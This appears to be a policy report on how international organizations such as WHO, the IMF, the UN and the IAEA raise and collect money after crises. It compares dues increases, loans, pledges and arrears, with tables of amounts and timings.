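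China announced the largest pledge, $500 million over five years. Anderson notes that it was unclear whether this sum included the increase in China's dues. If it did, the extra $50.2 million a year would make up half of the pledge. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China's voluntary giving remained low in 2025, although China had become the largest payer of dues. By October 2026, 17 months after the announcement, 林 could find no record that any of the $500 million had arrived.

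The campaign brought in new donors but did little to loosen the conditions on gifts. In 2025 voluntary contributions still made up 83% of WHO's $3.1 billion in revenue. Only 8% of the voluntary money supporting the programme budget was fully flexible or restricted only to a broad theme.

### How much American money the dues replace

The United States paid the WHO an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. Its 2025 dues were higher, at $130.3 million. For 2024–2025 it had also committed $154 million in voluntary contributions to the base budget, or $77 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *African nations ask WHO for increased funding*.

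The second increase brings in $89.6 million a year from the remaining members. Their share of the first increase was about $75 million, so the two together bring in about $164 million a year.

| American money lost | $ million a year | Replaced by the second increase | Replaced by both increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues for 2025 | 130.3 | 69% | 126% |
| Dues and gifts to the base budget | 207.3 | 43% | 79% |
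| Dues and all gifts, average year | 681 | 13% | 24% |

The second increase better shows how much of the lost funding higher dues replaced, because WHO was already counting on the first when the United States left. The second increase makes up for about two-fifths of what the base budget lost. The third row shows the effect on WHO as a whole, including polio and emergency work, which members had never intended to fund through higher dues.

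Without the American share, WHO's dues for 2026–2027 come to about $1,075 million, only 12% more than the $956.9 million of 2022–2023 despite the 44% increase. If prices rose by 3% a year in between, WHO has almost the same dues income in real terms as before the reform, even though the remaining members are paying more.

### Debts and departures in 2026

The United States also left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* gives WHO's estimate from January 2025, and later reports put the debt at about $280 million. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The State Department disputes that the United States had to pay before leaving, and WHO can't force it to pay.

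In May 2026 WHO's members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch. The threat is weak because the American government has already stopped attending meetings. Forty-six other members also did not pay their 2025 dues within the year.

Argentina has also announced its withdrawal. Unlike the United States, it had not reserved a right to leave when it joined, and Tedros advised the Executive Board in January 2026 not to accept its notice. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that the Board nevertheless recommended that the Assembly accept the notice. Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw* reports that Israel, which backed Argentina's proposal, warned that it was under pressure to withdraw.

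The two countries matter little to the budget because their dues for 2026 come to $7.6 million, about 1.4% of what WHO expects from all the remaining members. China now owes 26% of that total, a larger share than the United States used to owe, so WHO would face a serious shortfall if China stopped paying.

### Did the reform work?

Tedros told the Executive Board in February 2026 that WHO would have been "in a far worse situation" without the higher dues (UN News, 2026). By then WHO had raised about 85% of its base budget for 2026–2027, leaving a gap of roughly $630 million. Without the two increases, WHO would have had about $330 million less over the biennium, making the gap about 50% larger. The increases went through while many governments were reducing their donations.

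In May 2025 Tedros said that WHO had secured 60% of its next base budget, compared with 50% at the same point two years earlier. This is weaker evidence for the reform than it looks, because WHO had just cut that budget by a fifth. The $2.6 billion it had secured was only 49% of the original $5.3 billion.

Higher dues may also lead some governments to reduce their voluntary contributions. Germany's draft budget for 2027 raises its WHO dues slightly but cuts flexible money for pandemic preparedness by 15.3%, according to Health Policy Watch. Germany is cutting global health spending generally, so the two changes may be unrelated. But if other donors reduce their voluntary contributions as their dues rise, WHO will gain less than the increase in dues.

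The reform arguably came too late, since members could have started raising dues after Ebola, when WHO's dependence on a few donors was already well known. If dues had reached 50% by 2025, members other than the United States would have been paying about $850 million a year in flexible money, rather than the $537 million due in 2026. WHO could then have kept many more of its staff.

Raising dues earlier would not have protected WHO from the United States' withdrawal. The United States provided about 18% of WHO's total funding but 22% of its dues, so an organization funded entirely by dues would have lost a larger share of its income. Dues are more reliable than gifts as long as members stay and pay, but the scale assigns the largest shares to the largest economies.

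On balance, the reform succeeded in raising money, and did so unusually quickly. By 2025 it still raised too little to replace a donor the size of the United States, but members had never designed it to do that.

### The next step

Raising dues to $2,182 million in 2028–2029 would now take a 58% increase in a single biennium. Two more increases of 20% would bring dues to about $1,984 million in 2030–2031, or 45% of the 2022–2023 base budget. Members would have to approve two increases of about 26% to reach 50% by then. All these totals include the American share, which nobody is paying. Without it, meeting the 50% target would bring in only 39% of the base budget.

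Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and one of seven candidates to succeed Tedros, wants dues to cover more than half of the budget. He told AFP that the cost would not be high, not even $100 million, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*. Each country's increase would be smaller than that, but the remaining step to the target would raise total dues by about $400 million a year. China would owe about $80 million of the increase at its present rate, and the smallest payers would owe about $4,000 each.

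The Executive Board's new chair, Tandin Wangchuk, raised the subject of dues in his opening speech in May 2026 (WHO, 2026). If WHO keeps to its usual timetable, members will vote on the 2028–2029 budget in May 2027, at the same Assembly that elects the next director-general.

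## IMF lending resources after the 2008 financial crisis

Within 199 days of the collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008, governments had promised the IMF an extra $500 billion. WHO's members, by comparison, took 29 months to adopt a plan for higher dues, which at full size would bring in about $1.2 billion more every two years. Governments could promise the IMF so much so quickly partly because the money was lending capacity, which they expected to get back. A reform that doubled the IMF's permanent resources came into force only in January 2016, more than seven years after Lehman's collapse, mainly because it also changed how many votes each government had.

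### Where the IMF's money comes from

The IMF lends mainly from credit lines that its members provide. Congressional Research Service analysts, who advise the US Congress, divide these into three kinds:

- Quotas are the amounts that all members must commit. A member's quota also determines its voting power and how much it can normally borrow.
- The New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) are a standing credit line from 40 members and central banks that have volunteered. The IMF can activate it when quotas may not be enough.
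- Bilateral loans are temporary agreements between the IMF and a single government or central bank.

Special drawing rights (SDRs) are a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to its members in proportion to their quotas. A government can exchange its SDRs for dollars, euros or other major currencies. An allocation therefore adds to members' own reserves, not to the amount the IMF can lend. The IMF also uses the SDR as its unit of account, and in late 2025 one SDR was worth about $1.35.

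These commitments cost a member's budget much less than their size suggests:

| Type | Effect on votes | Cost to a member's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Sets each member's voting power | Usually none, because the member receives a claim on the IMF in return |
| NAB | None | None until the IMF draws on it, and then the lender earns interest |
| Bilateral loan | None | Same as the NAB |
| SDR allocation | None | None while the member keeps its SDRs, and interest if it spends them |

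When the IMF draws $1 billion from a lender, the lender's cash falls by $1 billion and its claim on the IMF rises by the same amount. The lender can normally get its money back early if it runs short of reserves, so it can still count the claim as part of its reserves. The IMF pays interest to its lenders and also pays members for the use of their quota money.

The US Treasury regards a quota increase as an exchange of assets with no budget cost, according to *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* by the Bretton Woods Committee, a Washington group that supports the IMF and the World Bank. But the commitment has some cost, because lenders take on some risk that borrowers won't repay and might have earned more by investing the money elsewhere. US law also gives Congress a role in quota increases, and the administration asked for both authorization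 and appropriations in the US Treasury's *Treasury International Programs*.

### Seven months to a promise

The IMF already had money to lend when the crisis began. By February 2009 it had committed about $50 billion to countries including Belarus, Latvia and Pakistan, according to the news item *In Brief*. The IMF had about $200 billion in lendable resources, not counting new money from Japan.

Japan was the first country to offer the IMF additional money. In November 2008, shortly before the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met to discuss the crisis, Prime Minister Taro Aso offered to lend the IMF up to $100 billion. The IMF's *Borrowing Agreement with the Government of Japan* (2009) set out the terms, and the two sides signed it on 13 February 2009, five months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The loan raised the IMF's lendable resources by half, and the IMF's managing director,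 Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called it the largest supplementary contribution a member had ever made (IMF, 2009).

The G20 leaders met again in London on 2 April 2009 and promised to treble the IMF's resources to $750 billion. The G20's *Declaration on Delivering Resources through the International Financial Institutions* (2009) lists the steps:

1. Members would lend the IMF $250 billion bilaterally at once.
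2. The IMF would fold those loans into an enlarged NAB, which would grow by up to $500 billion and include more countries.
3. The IMF would allocate SDRs worth $250 billion.
4. Members would complete the next review of quotas by January 2011.

The declaration's total of $850 billion consists of the $500 billion for the IMF, the $250 billion of SDRs and $100 billion of extra lending by development banks. VoxEU, a website for economists, reported more than $1 trillion for all the international financial institutions. Only $500 billion of this was new IMF lending capacity, which included the immediate loans, the $100 billion that Japan had already promised and another $100 billion from the European Union (IMF, 2009).

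Governments offered much less money when they could not expect to get it all back. The G20 promised $6 billion of extra finance over two to three years for the poorest countries, whose low-interest loans need a subsidy. It planned to raise this from IMF gold sales and surplus income rather than from national treasuries.

Three weeks after the London summit, governments had pledged $360 billion of the $500 billion planned for the IMF, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2009), a British group critical of the IMF. These pledges are better evidence of how far governments still had to go than the wording the group cited as evidence of backsliding. The G7 finance ministers had promised "up to" $500 billion, but the London declaration had already used the same words.

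### How long the money took

The IMF first drew on the bilateral loans on 28 July 2009, borrowing SDR 1,287 million from Japan, SDR 128.7 million from Canada and SDR 59.4 million from Norway's central bank (IMF 2009). The total was about $2.3 billion, 87% of it from Japan, and was less than 1% of the $250 billion promised for immediate use.

The small drawing doesn't mean the loans had failed, because the IMF still had quota money to lend and used the loans to supplement it. A credit line can also be useful before anyone draws on it, since investors may be less likely to pull money out of a country if they know the IMF could lend to it. The Flexible Credit Line gives eligible countries access to a loan they may never need, and the G20 supported this use of IMF money when it welcomed the credit line and Mexico's decision to apply for it.

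Times in the table start from Lehman's collapse. For the measures agreed at the London summit, the decision date is that of the summit, although the IMF's own bodies still had to approve the details.

| Money | Amount | Time to decision | Time to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's loan | Up to $100 billion | 2 months to the offer | 5 months to signing, 10 months to the first drawing |
| Early bilateral loans as a whole | $250 billion | 6½ months | 10 months to the first drawing |
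| SDR allocation | $250 billion | 6½ months | 11 months |
| Enlarged NAB | Up to $500 billion, including the early loans | 6½ months | 30 months |
| Doubling of quotas | About SDR 238 billion | 27 months | 88 months |

The IMF distributed the special drawing rights (SDRs) in August 2009. Because SDRs are distributed according to quotas, about 60% went to rich countries, most of which didn't need them. The enlarged New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) didn't take effect until March 2011 because its members had to agree on how to share a much larger commitment with countries that were joining for the first time. The early loans gave the IMF funds in the meantime.

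### The 2010 reform

In December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors, where every member has a seat, agreed to double quotas and shift part of the voting power to emerging economies such as China. It also approved an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty that changed how members choose the Executive Board, which runs the IMF day to day. The quota increases could not take effect until the amendment was in force.

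The amendment needed approval from members with 85% of the votes. The United States had more than 15%, so the amendment could not pass without it. Under American law, the administration needed the approval of Congress to accept the reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*. President Obama's administration included the reform in its budget requests for fiscal years 2014 through 2016. The first request came out in 2013, so Congress was not responsible for all of the delay.

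Supporters of the reform argued that emerging economies had too few votes for their size, which made the IMF less legitimate and less able to work with all its members. They also feared that those countries would set up alternatives to the IMF.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the opponents thought the enlarged NAB already gave the IMF enough money to deal with crises. It says some also doubted that emerging economies supported the existing norms of international financial institutions, and feared that giving them more votes would lead to policies further from those that rich countries preferred.

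Members of the US Congress who opposed the IMF's 2010 quota reform could reasonably argue that the IMF already had enough money. The New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) could provide about $510 billion, and in 2012, during the euro area debt crisis, governments promised at least another $430 billion in bilateral loans. These loans kept the IMF well funded while the reform awaited approval, which gave Congress less reason to act quickly. Supporters of the reform could not point to a borrower that the IMF had turned away for lack of money.

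Congress approved the reform on 18 December 2015 as part of a large spending law, and the IMF (2015) welcomed the vote the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* describes the conditions Congress attached. The American representative at the IMF would have to consult Congress before the IMF made unusually large loans. Congress also wanted the IMF to abolish the "systemic exemption", a 2010 rule that let it lend such sums to heavily indebted countries if a default might spread to others. IMF staff already supported ending the rule, so this condition was a small concession for the IMF.

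The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and members that had accepted their increases could then pay them (IMF).

Cost can't explain Congress's delay in approving the IMF's 2010 quota reform, which reduced the American commitment to the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) by about as much as it raised the American quota. In June 2009, less than three months after the London summit, Congress had approved an American contribution of about $100 billion to the enlarged NAB. Unlike the quota reform, that credit line did not change other countries' voting power.

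### The quota increase agreed in 2023

Members agreed on another quota increase on 15 December 2023, after the *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023). Every quota would rise by 50%, taking the total from about SDR 476 billion to SDR 715 billion (Yaregal 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). The extra SDR 238 billion is worth about $320 billion.

The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that voting shares would stay the same because all quotas would rise by the same proportion. The increase still had not taken effect by the autumn of 2026. It needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas and of participants with 90% of the NAB credit line.

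| Date | Members that had consented | Share of quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | 109 | 70.22% |
| 29 October 2025 | 132 | 72.78% |
| Needed | | 85% |

Between April and October 2025, 23 more members consented, but they added only 2.56 percentage points because most were small. China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom had all consented by October. The April figures come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent* (2025) and the October figures from its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025).

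The increase can't take effect without the United States, which holds about 17.4% of total quotas. Even if every other member consented, their combined share would be only 82.6%, less than the required share. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would let the American government accept an increase of SDR 41.5 billion, or 50% of its current quota of SDR 83 billion.

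The American government supports the increase but has struggled to get it through Congress. A spending law passed in March 2026 left it out, according to Reuters reporter Lawder. Lawder and Shalal report that in April the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year. In October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department was still working to secure approval. He also said the IMF "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The second statement was probably meant to discourage requests for more money, but it doesn't help persuade legislators that the increase is urgent.

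The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to their quota increases, most recently on 8 May 2026, when it moved the deadline to 15 November (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its foreign operations bill, the usual place for US quota funding, on 16 November, one day after that deadline.

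The IMF has again relied on loans while it waits for a quota increase to take effect. In 2024 it asked lenders to extend their bilateral agreements, which would otherwise have ended that year. By October 2025, 36 of the 42 lenders had done so. Their agreements were worth SDR 122.6 billion, or 86% of the total. Without the other six, the IMF's lending capacity was about 2% lower. Most of the 36 agreements expire at the end of 2027 if the quota increase hasn't taken effect by then.

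If the 50% quota increase takes effect, the bilateral loans will end and the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) will shrink. The IMF's lending capacity would stay at roughly $1 trillion, but more of it would come from permanent quotas. Georgieva argues that the IMF could use this money more readily than borrowed money, which would be an improvement, though a smaller one than the 50% figure suggests.

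### Why loans are easier to get than quotas

The money promised to the IMF in 2009 came quickly because each lender could decide for itself and received an asset in return. Many of the lenders are also central banks, which hold foreign reserves and don't have to ask a legislature for a grant each year. Of the 36 lenders that had extended their agreements by October 2025, 26 were central banks.

Quota increases take longer because nearly all members have to agree. The 2010 reform also shifted voting power between members, so governments that stood to lose influence could hold up the money. The 2023 increase left voting shares unchanged but has still been slow, because it needs an American law and Congress can delay with little consequence while the IMF has plenty to lend.

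China holds 6.4% of IMF quotas, slightly less than Japan's 6.5%, although it is now charged a far larger share of WHO's dues than Japan is. The UN can update its scale of dues regularly because paying more doesn't give a country more votes. At the IMF, a similar change would give China more influence and other members less. Members adopted guiding principles for future quota reforms in April 2026 (IMF, 2026), and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants any future shift to use a new formula that reflects members' place in the world economy. Agreeing on that formula could be the hardest part of the next quota review.

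### What inspectors and regulators could copy

Most of what made the 2009 expansion of IMF lending resources easy does not apply to organizations that inspect or regulate. A contribution to the IAEA pays for salaries, travel and laboratory work, so a government cannot count it as a reserve asset. The IMF's lending capacity can calm investors even when it is unused, but the IAEA can't inspect a nuclear plant without first hiring inspectors.

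In 2026, American policy treated the IMF and the UN differently. While the administration was asking Congress for the IMF quota increase, the House spending bill for 2027 proposed cutting assessed UN funding by $1.8 billion, with nothing for the UN's regular budget, according to *Diaz-Balart Floor Remarks on H.R. 8595*. Accounting explains only part of the difference. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* also credits American influence, since the United States holds about 16% of the votes, enough to veto major IMF decisions. An inspectorate could also give its largest funders extra votes, but the countries it inspects might then trust it less.

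The IMF can also pay its staff from its own income, which most organizations can't do. It earns a margin of 0.6 percentage points on its lending rate and uses investment income to help meet its administrative costs, according to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Income Position for FY 2026 and FY 2027-2028* (2026). An inspectorate such as the IAEA has no borrowers to charge, but governments could give it an endowment. To cover the €43.0 million that the IAEA had to find from donors for nuclear security in 2026, an endowment paying out 3% a year would need about €1.4 billion. Governments might keep a claim on that capital, but they would lose the income it could have earned them, a cost that may not appear in a budget.

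Ordinary loans could help with buildings and equipment. If the IAEA had borrowed the €80 million its laboratories needed in 2009 and repaid it over 20 years, the loan would have cost €4 million a year plus interest. That fits more easily under a cap on annual growth than a single large bill. But members would still have to repay it through their dues.

Credit lines would probably be most useful for covering late dues, which left both the IAEA and the OPCW short of cash in 2026. If the dues are likely to arrive, a small credit line from a few governments could keep inspectors working until then, at the cost of some interest. It would not help much if a large payer had decided not to pay.

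## From pledge to cash

An inspectorate or a health agency, unlike the IMF, can do little with a pledge until the cash arrives. A gift has to pass through several steps before it pays for any work, and money can be lost or delayed at each one. Dues can also go unpaid, although members owe them by treaty, and in 2026 unpaid dues almost left the UN without cash.

### Five stages

A donor first announces a gift, then signs an agreement, then pays. The organization releases the money to a programme, and the programme spends it.

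The amount first announced is often the least reliable figure. Pledges are non-binding, as the World Bank's *Global Ebola Response Resource Tracking* (2015) notes, so a donor can include money it had already promised or combine several years of funding into one large sum. China's $500 million pledge to WHO comes to $100 million a year, and some of that may be dues it owes anyway. Outsiders may also be unable to trace the money. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank announced up to $400 million, but the UN's database of humanitarian funding listed only about $197 million of it, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The gap doesn't prove that the Bank broke its promise, because some spending went through channels that the database may not have covered.

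A government may need its parliament to approve the money before it signs an agreement, and parliaments can change their minds. The US Congress provided $1,543 million for dues to international organizations in the 2025 fiscal year. OpenOMB's *Contributions to International Organizations*, a record of US budget decisions, shows a later cut of $169 million, or 11%.

Exchange rates can reduce the value of a contribution even when the donor pays the full amount it pledged. If a government pledges €10 million when a euro is worth $1.20, an agency that works in dollars expects $12 million. If the euro has fallen to $1.08 by the time the government pays, the agency gets $10.8 million.

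An organization may still be unable to use the money once it arrives. Processing delays kept WHO from using Ebola money until ten weeks after its first appeal, and ICAO spent about half of what it had planned to spend on aviation security in 2002–2004, partly because it was slow to hire. Even when donors pay on time, little may happen for a year.

### What happened to the Ebola pledges

Karen Grépin, a health policy researcher at New York University, used the UN database to compare pledges with payments during the epidemic. Donors had pledged $2.89 billion by 31 December 2014, but press reports of her study disagree about how much had arrived. Healio (2015) reports $1.09 billion, or 38%, and Medical Xpress' *Only a third of Ebola aid pledges delivered* (2015) reports about a third. Medical Xpress' *Only two-thirds of donations to Ebola crisis have reached affected countries* (2015), published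 a day earlier, reports $1.9 billion.

The lower figure, $1.09 billion, is probably right. According to a later review, *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika*, a UN report counted almost six times as much money paid out as Grépin did. If Grépin's figure were $1.9 billion, the UN report's count of payments would be about $11 billion, but it counted just over $9 billion in pledges. If Grépin's figure were $1.09 billion, donors would have paid roughly two-thirds of those pledges.

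Payment rates also differed widely between donors. The United States had pledged about $900 million and paid out $855 million, or 95%. If those figures are comparable with the totals, the other donors together had paid about $235 million of nearly $2 billion, or 12%. Grépin argued that the delays may have helped the virus to spread and so raised the cost of stopping it.

Money for rebuilding came no faster. Donors promised $4.5 billion in 2015, the year the UN held a recovery conference on 9 and 10 July. By late January they had paid $1.32 billion, according to KFF's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The figures came from a tracking project set up by the three affected governments and the UN.

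The payments for Syria's chemical weapons offer a comparison:

| Appeal | Promised or paid | Paid | Share | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola response | $2.89 billion | $1.09 billion | 38% | 9 months after WHO's first appeal |
| Ebola recovery | $4.5 billion | $1.32 billion | 29% | About 6½ months after the conference |
| Removing Syria's chemical weapons | €62.7 million | €26.2 million | 42% | 5 months after the Ghouta attack |
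| The same, six months later | | €62.6 million | About 100% | 11 months after the attack |

Early counts like these are a better measure of how quickly donors pay than of whether they meant their pledges. The Syrian operation had looked no better than the Ebola response at first, but it had deadlines and a few large contracts. Rebuilding a health system takes years, and donors may sensibly pay for it in stages.

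The records were poor. ONE, a campaign group, found that at one point four tracking systems gave figures for Germany's Ebola money that differed by almost $100 million. The 2014–2019 review drew on 23 articles and found totals for Ebola money paid out ranging from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion, depending on the source. A single percentage for "pledges kept" therefore means little without the list of donors, the dates and the definition of payment.

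### Why members fall behind on their dues

Dues should be simpler to collect than pledges, because each member gets a bill once the budget passes. The UN expects payment within 30 days. In 2026, 55 of its 193 members paid their regular budget dues on time, and 141 had paid in full by 30 September, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

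Dues unpaid after the deadline are called arrears. Many arrears are just late payments. *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) explains that many countries pay in instalments through the year. UN rules bar the organization from borrowing from banks, so it slows its spending until the money comes. Salaries take about 70% of the regular budget, which leaves little else to cut.

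Some governments can't pay. Venezuela owed about $38 million in January 2026, and the UN did not expect to get it because of sanctions and the country's finances. The UN charges the United States about 26% of peacekeeping costs, but Congress caps payments at 25%, so American arrears grow a little even when Washington pays all that its law allows. For a new UN office supporting the security force in Haiti, the US Office of Management and Budget put the American share at $78.3 million and the payment at $75 million.

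Other governments withhold money deliberately. The US Office of Management and Budget planned to pay none of the $270 million still owed to the UN's regular budget for the 2025 fiscal year, but to pay 66% of the amount owed to FAO and all of the amounts owed to the IAEA and the OPCW. By October, however, the OPCW had received only a fifth of its American dues for 2026.

Withholding dues can win concessions. In the late 1990s the United States owed so much that it was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress then tied repayment to reforms through the Helms–Biden legislation, and the United States won a lower share of the dues (Congressional Research Service, *The United States and United Nations Reform*, 2026). Some members of Congress still see funding as their best means of pressing for change, while others think the United States has a harder time persuading other governments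 when it doesn't pay. In April 2026 the administration reportedly offered to pay a "significant" part of the US debt if the UN changed its pension system and cut more senior posts.

### The UN runs short of cash

By October 2025 the UN had borrowed all the money in its Working Capital Fund, the reserve it uses while it waits for dues, according to the United Nations (2025). The United States paid nothing that year. The UN collected 76.7% of its 2025 dues, and members still owed $1.56 billion at the end of December, more than twice as much as a year before.

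In January 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". He thought this shortage differed from earlier ones because some members had formally announced that they would not pay (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*). A UN official warned that the organization might have to close its New York headquarters by August.

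Members had just cut the 2026 budget, along with almost 19% of the UN's posts. The Congressional Research Service puts the budget cut at 15%, but IISD reports a budget $270 million below that of 2025, which works out to a cut of about 7%. Either cut still leaves the UN short of cash if a member that owes 22% of the budget pays nothing. Guterres wrote that the UN could not fully carry out the 2026 budget unless payments improved greatly, according to Prothom Alo's *Guterres warns UN could run out of cash by July* (2026).

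An old accounting rule made things worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to members against their future dues, even if the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Suppose members approve a $100 million budget and a member that owes 22% of it pays nothing. The UN spends the $78 million it has. Under the old rule, the missing $22 million counted as unspent, so the UN took that amount off the next year's bills. If the next budget is also $100 million and the same member again pays nothing, the others pay 78% of $78 million, or about $61 million.

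On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended, for a four-year trial, the UN's practice of returning unspent money to members even when it had never received that money. The UN's *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* puts the benefit at more than $1.2 billion over twelve months, because the UN expected to return about $320 million instead of $1.5 billion. Members that pay in full lose a discount on later bills as a result.

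In August the US government told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed (Associated Press, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, 2026). Some of the late money arrived in September, when the US paid $827 million and China paid $641 million towards the regular budget. On 30 September members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. One member owed over 90% of the $1.46 billion. Unpaid peacekeeping dues had risen from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion.

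### The same problem at the IAEA

The IAEA also risked running out of money in September 2023. It was missing about €220 million of its €650 million budget, and the United States and China together owed €137 million of that, according to Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff*. The director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency might be "grinding to a halt" within a month.

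In May 2026, €124.2 million of the agency's dues were unpaid, equal to nearly a third of the total for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). The agency had still used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025. It probably did so by spending cash it would need the following year, which would help explain the shortage in June 2026.

Unpaid dues hurt the agency far more than the budget freeze. Zero nominal growth cost it 3.8% of its regular budget in 2026. A government that wanted to strengthen inspections that year could have done more by paying its dues in January than by voting for a price adjustment.

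### What helps

Publishing payment records is the cheapest remedy. The CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty, regularly publishes lists of who has paid, such as *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). A list can embarrass a careless government and lets managers see which money is late, but it does little about a government that openly refuses to pay. The number of UN members that had paid in full by the end of September rose from 136 in 2025 to 141 in 2026, but nobody can tell whether publicity caused this, and the increase barely affected the total debt.

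Pledge records have to be consistent before anyone can use them to press donors. In Devex's *Will new Ebola pledges face same old accountability problem*, people who had built their own tracker for ONE complained about the data. They could often find one part of a donor's pledge, but no single place showed what donors had promised, what they had paid and what was still missing. The UN Office of the Special Envoy on Ebola published three reports on money announced and paid, the last of which was *Resources for Results III* (2015). By the following January, less than a third of the recovery money had arrived, so tracking alone did not make donors pay quickly.

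Multi-year agreements should help more with hiring, because an organization that knows its income for three years can offer a three-year contract. Ten of ICAO's donors seem to have paid once and stopped, which shows the need for such agreements. There is less evidence that governments will sign them or keep to them. Most donors to WHO's emergency fund, for example, have kept deciding year by year. An agreement also can't bind a legislature that controls the money, as the American cut of 2025 showed.

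A reserve fund works well when members pay late, because the organization can refill it once the money comes in, but it fails when a large payer refuses to pay. The UN emptied its reserve in 2025, and the OPCW did the same in 2026 while it waited for American dues. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its Working Capital Fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would cover about a month of work, or 30% of the dues outstanding in May 2026. The EU supports the idea and expects members to discuss the details in 2027.

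The strongest penalty is loss of the vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes as much as its dues for the previous two full years can't vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that it was unable to pay. APLN judges that a similar rule at the IAEA has so far been enough to prevent long defaults. The threat also helped bring about the American repayments of the late 1990s, but Venezuela has lost its vote and still hasn't paid.

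In January 2026 a UN spokesman confirmed that the United States, too, could lose its vote in the General Assembly, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The penalty would be milder for the United States than for most members, because it would keep its Security Council veto. The rule also lets a government keep its vote while owing nearly two years of dues, if it pays just enough to stay under the limit.

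## Which crises bring money, how much and how fast

Late dues and slowly paid pledges affect how much of the promised money arrives. The amount promised varies even more between crises, from nothing to a tripling of an organization's resources.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases roughly in order of speed and compares them on the five measures. Time usually runs from the day of the accident, attack or collapse. For Ebola it runs from WHO's first appeal in March 2014, for COVID-19 from 31 December 2019, and for the OPCW's attribution team from the Russian veto of November 2017. The percentages for WHO's fund and dues are relative to one year of its 2022–2023 base budget.

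| Case | Size against earlier budget | Time to decision | Time to cash | Share that recurs | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW: removing Syria's weapons, gifts | 84% of a year's regular budget | 37 days | Within 56 days | Almost none | About 100% after 11 months |
| WHO: gifts in the first year of COVID-19 | Earmarked gifts up 50% | Unknown | A few weeks, from its emergency fund | About 6% after three years | Unknown |
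| World Bank: pandemic insurance | No earlier budget; $196 million | 118 days | 136 days | None | All that the contracts allowed |
| ACT-Accelerator | No earlier budget; nearly $19 billion in 2021 | About 4 months | Unknown | None | About a third of the 2021–2022 request |
| Ebola response, all gifts | No single budget; $2.89 billion pledged | Unknown | 10 weeks, at WHO | Unknown | 38% after 9 months |
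| IAEA: Fukushima | About 1% a year in gifts | 6 months | Under 10 months, by transfer | Unknown, probably small | Unknown |
| IMF: loans | Lending capacity up 200% | 6½ months | 10 months | All so far, partly as quotas | Paid only when the IMF draws |
| ICAO: security audits and related work | About 7% a year | 9 months | About 10 months | Most, as dues from 2011 | 70% of the request by mid-2004 |
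| OPCW: attribution team | About 3% | 12 months | 14 months | About two-thirds | Unknown |
| WHO: emergency fund after Ebola | About 1.5% a year | 14 months | Unknown | About a third by 2025 | Unknown |
| IMF: quotas | Quotas up 100% | 27 months | 88 months | All | Unknown |
| Pandemic Fund | No earlier budget; just under $1 billion a year | 2 to 3 years | Unknown | Unknown | 84% of pledges by mid-2025 |
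| WHO: higher dues | 4% from the first increase, 10% from both | 29 months to the plan, 41 to the first vote | 48 months | All except the American share | Unknown |
| Chernobyl Shelter Fund | No earlier budget; €87 million a year | 11 years | Over 11 years | None planned | Unknown |
| IAEA: dues after Iraq | 6%, rising to 10% | 12 years | 12½ years | Nearly all | Unknown |
| IAEA: dues after Chernobyl | 0% in real terms | No decision | No new money | Does not apply | Does not apply |

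No organization got permanent money within a year of a crisis. The money approved quickly was all gifts, loans, insurance that donors had bought in advance, or transfers within a budget. Most of it stopped when the emergency ended. ICAO's audits lasted because members later funded them with dues instead of gifts, and the IMF's extra lending capacity lasted because members later replaced some of their loans with quotas.

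Increases in dues last longer than gifts and loans, but they are small. At the OPCW, WHO and the IAEA, they added between 3% and 10% to the earlier budget. Gifts and loans can be many times larger.

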